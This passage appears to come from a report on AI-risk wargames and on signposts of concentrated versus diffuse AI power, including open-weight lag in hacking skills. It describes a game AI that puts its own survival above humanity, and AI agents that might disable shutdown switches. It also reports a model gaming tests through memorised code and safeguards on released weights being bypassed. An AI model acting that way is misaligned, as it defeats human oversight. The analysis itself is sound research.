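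Viral Uplift is closer to Bostrom's fear of individuals with weapons of mass destruction. Shenk and colleagues list capabilities that would help, including monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, better biological surveillance with early warning, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Testing wastewater for a virus poses little threat to anyone's freedom, but more intelligence work could threaten it, depending on whom the agencies watch.

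### Intelligence Rising

Unlike RAND's players, those in Intelligence Rising can change the course of the crisis, because each team tries to win and the facilitator works out what happens when their plans conflict. The game grew out of role plays that Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford began in 2017. *Intelligence Rising*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin worked on the game, lists five versions for different audiences.

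*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in all. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. It does this without knowing the other teams' choices, and can keep some of its own secret. The facilitator then works out the combined results of the open choices and settles the secret ones privately.

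Players can attempt almost anything, from poaching a rival's researchers to blockading Taiwan. The facilitator decides whether it works, often by rolling dice, considering each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Research advances through several levels towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

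Most games turn into a race. Companies get ahead of governments, which react to problems that the previous generation of AI caused. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments often try to negotiate near the end but usually run out of time. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually cheats.

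The trailing team may attack the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers have become more concerned about this. In about a third of the more recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Occasionally a team wins before anyone has built the most advanced AI, because its cyber power gives it a decisive strategic advantage.

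More often, several teams build that AI in the last turn. Each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. This rule makes competition look more dangerous than it might be, because it doesn't let an aligned system bargain with a misaligned one, as it can in Veld's story about competing AIs.

When a team is about to deploy such a system, the facilitator nearly always offers it the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team has ever accepted. This is the most striking result, and it doesn't depend on the dice. Many of those players knew and cared about AI safety, but they also knew that the game was about to end and that nobody would actually die, which may have made them more reckless than a real executive would be.

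The facilitators concluded that an agreement to protect other countries' autonomy is critical if one AI system becomes dominant. Without it, governments may attack to prevent a rival from permanently imposing its values on them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, though committed to Western values, say they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory if China guarantees that Western states can keep their own systems of government. They ask what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, but don't have an answer.

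Disorder caused by many users has little chance to occur in this game because no team plays criminals or terrorists. The designers tried adding other actors in early versions, but those that could neither build nor regulate advanced AI rarely affected the result. Leaving such actors out is a sensible way to simplify a race, but it means that 43 races can't show whether this kind of disorder is less likely than domination by one actor.

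### The AI Futures exercise

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote AI 2027. Their own exercise follows a similar course of AI progress, but the players can reach a different ending.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US President, another played his chief of staff, and a third represented the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, which grew more capable in every round.

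A dice roll at the start of the game set the values of the AI that Adler played. The AI would put its own survival above the good of humanity if forced to choose between them, though it wasn't evil. Adler then had to pursue those values against the other players. He points out that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than he could.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
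|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Usually 8 to 12, in teams | About a dozen in Adler's session, each with a role |
| **The AI** | A technology that teams develop | A character with its own aims |
| **Time** | Two years a turn | A few months a round |
| **Use of dice** | Whether actions succeed and whether the final AI is safe | Which values the AI starts with |
| **Sessions** | 43 | About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027* |
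| **Usual ending** | A race, with late deals that tend to fail | Often upheaval and a grand treaty, according to Kokotajlo |

The two games tend to end differently, but this doesn't show which ending is more realistic. In Kokotajlo's game, a person plays the AI, so other players can bargain with it and reach a treaty that includes it. In Intelligence Rising, the AI's intentions stay unknown until the last roll. Kokotajlo's remark about treaties is also a designer's impression, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues at least reviewed a defined set of games.

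### How designers and players affect the results

Even that review had weaknesses, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators who supplied the observations had also designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped write the paper. They had completed written record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

Most players came from groups already interested in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students. The list has no separate category for government departments.

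The games' facilitators observed that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, and behaved more predictably. But most players came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western leaders, so the China teams' behaviour is evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government, not of what it would do. Even American players had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

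Avin (2024) thinks role plays are among the most promising ways to explore the future of AI, but says they need to be realistic and draw on data. Repeating a game doesn't make it more realistic if the same people choose the crisis each time.

### From players' advice to government action

An after-action report records what the players wanted. To show that a game changed a government, someone would have to trace a law, plan, budget or official body back to the game and rule out other causes as far as possible.

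The US exercise Eligible Receiver shows how hard it is to separate the effects of an exercise from those of real events. In June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency used publicly available tools to break into military networks. In February 1998, real hackers broke in while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. At the end of that year the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, after the exercise had revealed the weakness and the real attack had made it much harder to ignore.

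Governments can also run a good exercise and then fail to act on its findings. In October 2016, British ministers and officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and learned that their plans couldn't cope with a severe one. Much of the follow-up work was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

RAND's AI games at least reach officials. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies to the Robot Insurgency sessions, and current political appointees and civil servants took part. They could take ideas back to their offices, but their attendance doesn't show that their departments adopted any of the recommendations.

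Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. In the same interview, he worried that if the United States paused AI development, China might continue and get ahead. A story about the dangers of racing can leave a reader more afraid of losing the race. It isn't possible to say whether the story changed Vance's mind without evidence of what he thought before reading it.

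The AI Futures Project has since become more interested in recommending policies to governments. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) announces a new scenario about how the US government should act, along with a "policy playbook". It also recommends testing policies by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. According to the project, many proposals fail this test, but the attempt also reveals what needs fixing.

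The shutdown switches that RAND's players wanted are a good candidate for this test. The story would have to explain who notices the attack and orders the shutdown, why the AI agents don't disable the switches first, and what stops a later president from using them against critics. If the writer can't find a believable answer, officials may have found a problem with the switches before a crisis.

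### Whether rehearsal improves judgement

Role play can help people predict what others will decide. In a 2002 study, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked how each would turn out. People relying on their own judgement were right 28 per cent of the time and experts in game theory 37 per cent. When groups acted out the conflicts instead, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time.

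Green's study is encouraging for games about how governments might react to one another. But the conflicts in it were between people, and Green knew how they had ended. Nobody can yet check a game about superintelligence against a real outcome. Players also can't learn how likely a crisis is by acting it out.

Playing a crisis game may even mislead players about how likely its scenario is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Imagining a candidate's victory made people think it more likely. An afternoon spent fighting rogue AI agents is much more vivid than that exercise, so it could have a similar effect. Critics make a similar point about the detailed story in *AI 2027*.

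The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, to convince players that progress might be faster than they had thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. Players who believed it ended up with more accurate expectations, but they would probably have been just as convinced if the designers had been wrong.

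The facilitators may have influenced themselves too. They say that running the games has made them much more worried that a race could lead to war. They have seen many players start a war, but they also wrote the rules that reward winning the race and decided whether each attack succeeded.

A more hopeful possibility is that games make people less sure of themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players generally arrive with some confidence in their beliefs about AI progress and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. That would be an improvement in judgement, but it is only the facilitators' impression, and their paper leaves evaluations of players to later work. The AI Futures Project likewise says in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* that people have found its exercise useful, but they could find it useful without learning anything true from it.

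A better test would be to have players estimate the probabilities of several dangers before and after a game, and to compare their answers with those of people who had only read the briefing. If the game merely made its own crisis seem more likely, the players' estimates for that crisis would rise while those for other dangers stayed the same or fell. For forecasts covering the next year or two, researchers could later check whose estimates had been more accurate.

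RAND plans to look for trends across more runs of the game and use those trends to judge which policies are best. More runs would give more reliable evidence of what players want, but they would not show whether the crisis is likely or whether the policies would work.

The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version, with language models in the other roles. With that many players, the organisers could vary the starting conditions at random. For example, open-weight models might keep up with the best private ones in half the games and fall years behind in the other half. The results would show how much the usual endings depend on the designers' assumptions.

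## Signposts that would tell the two outcomes apart

Governments can check whether the assumptions behind crisis games hold, even though the games can't show how likely their crises are. The table lists six signposts they can use.

| Signpost | Suggests concentration | Suggests diffusion | Latest value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lag of open-weight models** | Over a year and growing | A few months or less, even for dangerous skills | 4 months in general (May 2026); 6 to 7 months in cyber (October 2026) | It depends on the test |
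| **Changes of leader** | One company stays ahead for a year or more | Newcomers and open models take turns in front | Six changes among three companies (April 2025 to May 2026) | The best model may be secret |
| **Ownership of computing power** | One owner nears half the world total | Strong models run on ordinary computers | xAI has the largest site, at 946 megawatts (September 2026) | Owners can rent out their machines |
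| **Withheld capabilities** | A few insiders keep them for long periods | Developers publish them at once | OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group (September 2026) | Outsiders can't count models that nobody announces |
| **Automated AI research** | Progress speeds up at one company only | Many developers automate equally well | Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's work, with no sustained doubling of pace (August 2026) | The company grades itself |
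| **State involvement** | A government takes command of the leading projects | Governments can't enforce limits | A voluntary US accord and a US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Promises may change nothing |

The scenario studies don't set firm thresholds for these readings, so the ones in the table are rough.

### How far open-weight models lag

How far others lag behind the leader matters for both outcomes. In RAND's The New '90s, others can't catch up with the leader, while in The Wild Frontier, strong models spread to almost everyone.

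The best-known estimate of how far open models lag closed ones comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier estimate for 2023 to October 2025.

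Edwards and Emberson's test is generous to open models, because it counts one as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. They also think the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best systems.

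For the diffuse outcome, how far open-weight models lag the frontier in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

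The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it comparable in hacking to a model four months older, but in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In the newest estimate, from October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That doesn't prove the gap has widened since July, because AISI used different tests. A single strong model can also change the figure. Epoch AI estimated in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

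The gap has been widest on the hardest tasks. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 32 per cent, while The Decoder reports an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models. GLM-5.3 then did much better at completing attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance.

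But such scores can overstate what a model could do against unfamiliar software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may affect the scores of open and closed models more than the gap between them. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

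### What a four-month lag gives defenders

If open models are four months behind restricted ones, defenders have about four months after a dangerous capability first appears before it is freely available to everyone.

Four months is a cautious figure for general ability, because open-weight models take longer than the average lag to reach a given level. In Edwards and Emberson's scores, GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August 2025, and the first open-weight model to beat it was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 more than eight months later, in April 2026. By the stricter measure, the lag on the day Kimi K2.6 came out was only about five months, because the published lag counts back to the last day on which the open model would have been level with the leader, and no closed model scored above 151.6 until November. Defenders should instead count from the day the capability first appeared, since that shows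 how long open models took to reach it.

The wait was shorter in the most worrying case so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the arrival of similar capabilities in the open, less than five months after Mythos Preview.

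They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the dates are firmer evidence than their judgement that the models are comparable. Epoch's broader index suggests GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, since a lag of six to seven months would put the August release level with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Defenders might finish in time with a lag of seven months but not four. If they get access to the restricted model after 15 days, take 60 days to find and repair a flaw, and wait another 60 days for users to install the repair, they finish after 135 days. A lag of 120 days would leave attackers a 15-day opening, while a lag of 210 days would let defenders finish 75 days early.

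Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A model that could never have found a flaw may still exploit it once the fix is public. Defenders can therefore run out of time before any open model matches the restricted one, and they gain most by delivering a fix as soon as they publish it.

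Even so, an organisation can achieve a lot with a head start. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it gained access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so its monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. The count doesn't show how serious the bugs were, and few organisations can repair software as quickly as Mozilla.

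Uren (2026) argues in Lawfare's security newsletter that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The same week in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Uren is right that a restriction can't keep a capability scarce for long, but Mozilla made its repairs during the delay, and restricting the next model will give defenders time again.

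Four months is much too short to prepare for a biological threat. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. If an AI model gave amateurs real help with a pathogen, general protection such as clean air and wastewater monitoring would already have to be in place.

### Who leads and who owns the computers

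In *AI 2027* one company pulls away from the rest, so if that scenario is coming true, the lead should stop changing hands. That had not happened by May 2026. In Edwards and Emberson's scores, the lead had changed six times since April 2025, when OpenAI held it. xAI took the lead in July, OpenAI in August, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI in March.

Some of those changes may be noise. xAI led by 0.16 points in July 2025, but the range of uncertainty around its score was about ten points wide. Still, the small margins suggest that nobody was far ahead. At the end of May, OpenAI's best model scored 2.7 points more than Google's. By the stricter measure of the lag, eight points correspond to about six months, so OpenAI was roughly two months ahead.

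The indexes have since disagreed about which company leads. In September, Epoch's index ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 167, but at the end of the month Artificial Analysis's index had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead. Neither index can rank a secret model, so the company with the best released AI may not have the best AI overall.

Frequent changes of leader are not the diffuse outcome. The three companies that took the lead in turn all kept their leading models on servers they controlled. Customers could choose between the companies, much as they can in Silicon Blackmail, the European scenario in which three companies grow strong enough to defy governments.

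Computing power is harder to hide than a model. Epoch's ranking of 4 September 2026 puts Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. But the owner of the largest site doesn't necessarily own the most chips, and xAI did not regain the lead in Edwards and Emberson's scores after August 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined 725 billion dollars or so in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Several of these companies also rent computers to others, so a list of owners doesn't show who trains the strongest models.

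A better measure would be the share of all AI computing power that each company can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. A sharp rise in one company's share, through mergers or a government order like the one in *AI 2027*, would be a clear sign of concentration even if several companies' models still had similar scores.

The diffuse outcome depends more on the smallest computer that can run a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI within a year of its release. A capability could therefore start in one company's data centre, after a few months reach anyone who can rent a server, and run on home computers within about a year. A government might still track large servers, but it could do very little once the capability runs on home computers.

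### Which capabilities developers withhold

In their study of coups, Davidson and colleagues warn about exclusive access to the strongest AI. Two American developers now openly restrict who can use such AI. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because it could find flaws, turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the resulting programme, Project Glasswing, limits the model to a few major technology companies.

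OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Z.ai's two-week delay is much less restrictive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to warn a few software companies, but far too short for hospitals to install a fix. Once the weights were out, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round the remaining safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts.

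Which outcome a restriction on a model points toward depends on how long it lasts and who is still allowed to use the model. If independent researchers, courts and foreign hospitals can use it to protect themselves, the restriction concentrates power less than if only the developer and its government can. A restriction that remains after equally capable open models have spread would be suspicious, because it could no longer be keeping the capability from criminals.

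The public cases in this record mainly show how developers behave when they want credit for caution. They wouldn't include the undetected internal use that Stix and colleagues warn about.

### How much AI research is automated

A secret lead would grow fastest if the AI could improve itself, so research inside the companies is the most important signpost for the path in *AI 2027*. It is also the hardest to check. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of this work.

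The two findings are compatible, because automating a quarter of the work doesn't double its speed. Suppose the automated 26 per cent of the work used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none. If the rest takes as long as before, a project finishes in 74 per cent of the original time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the time. In reality, Claude's share of the work also takes some time, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

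Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the ratings depend on what counts as leading a piece of work. The company could also have commercial reasons to make the share look high, or political reasons to make the pace look safe. The rise over six months is stronger evidence than the exact figure, provided that Anthropic used the same definition throughout. An outside evaluator could check the rise by comparing how long similar projects take now with how long they took a year ago.

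The index covers only one company, so it can't show whether that company is pulling away from the others, as the concentrated outcome requires. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all speed up by the same amount, their lead over everyone else may grow without any of them dominating the other two. Comparable figures from every leading developer would therefore be more useful than a very precise figure from one.

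If the closed developers doubled their pace while open models stayed four months behind, the leaders' advantage would grow, but defenders would still have only four months to prepare for each new danger.

### What governments are doing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

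The accord could lead to either better oversight or closer control. If the auditors can publish unwelcome findings, other institutions will learn what AI the companies have. If only the companies and the White House see the findings, the president will learn which company has the strongest AI, but Congress won't. The first audit reports, and the list of people allowed to read them, will therefore be better evidence of which is happening than the signatures. A government order to merge projects or hand over chips would be a stronger sign of concentration.

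The accord also doesn't cover the developers most relevant to the diffuse outcome. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from Chinese companies, none of which signed it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* finds the same gap in the White House's earlier voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly not open ones. American rules could therefore become very strict for American companies without slowing the spread of the most capable open models.

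China's government could slow it, so its talks with the United States are relevant to both dangers. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The announcement shows that both governments want to talk, but not that either has accepted a limit.

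If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, open-weight models could fall twice as far behind the best closed ones within months. That would reduce the risk from rogue users, and fewer actors would have the newest AI. Observers would need the other signposts to tell whether one company had pulled ahead or two governments had restricted access.

### When both dangers grow together

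By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to their best hacking models, but anyone could download GLM-5.3 for free, and it was nearly as capable as the best models of a few months earlier. A government that looked only at the restricted models would see capability concentrated in a few companies and might want wider access, while one that looked only at GLM-5.3 would see capability spreading and might want tighter control.

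The dangers of domination by one actor and disorder caused by many can both grow even if the lag between open and closed models stays the same. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks that AI completes half the time. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could manage tasks roughly half as long.

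Early in 2026, the best closed models managed tasks that take an expert about three hours, so open models would have managed tasks that take about an hour and a half. The table shows what would happen if the doubling time and the lag stayed the same.

| Months later | Best closed models | Best open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
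| 11.4 | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 17.1 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

After 17 months, a rogue user with an open model could attempt tasks eight times as long as before, but the lead in task length held by users of the best closed model would also be eight times as large. Whether that lead brings dominance depends on what the closed model can do with longer tasks. The ability to disable a rival's missiles matters more than the ability to break into one more kind of network.

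Two people with access to the same model may have very different abilities if one can spend five times as much on running it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1 when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) instead of two million.

### Signposts that come too late

Damage is the most obvious signpost of disorder but the least useful, because it can appear after a model's weights are already public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026, which people came to call "Black October". He sees it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights about two months earlier, and nobody can now withdraw them.

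Even that wave of disclosures is ambiguous, because the count includes flaws that defenders report and repair as well as those that criminals exploit. Successful use of AI for defence would therefore also produce many disclosures. Lambert himself thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. Losses from attacks and victims' recovery times would measure disorder better than the number of flaws, though they come later still.

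Careful trials can be too slow as well. The laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices used models from mid-2025 and reported results in 2026. If open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in biology, open models as capable as those in the trial could have been available by the time the results came out. Governments need quicker tests before release, even if these are less reliable, and can use the slower trials to check how far to trust the quick tests.

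A country's share of world output would show domination by one actor only after it was well under way. The length of time one company has held the lead is also a slow signpost. The longest that any company led between April 2025 and March 2026 was a little over three months, so an observer might wait six months before concluding that one had pulled away. If that company's research ran at ten times its ordinary pace during those six months, it would make five years of progress.

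Anthropic's research index has a milder form of this problem. Its August figure came out on 17 September. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters at today's pace, but reports have to become more frequent as research speeds up, which is when a company has the strongest reasons to keep them secret. Regulators could set the schedule now and require an immediate report if the pace doubled for, say, two months in a row.

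Data centres give the earliest warning, because companies need land, power and permits long before they can use the chips. If governments require companies to disclose contracts for restricted models, those contracts also show early who will have access. For open models, the last useful warning comes from testing the finished model before its developer publishes the weights, and Z.ai allowed two weeks for this.
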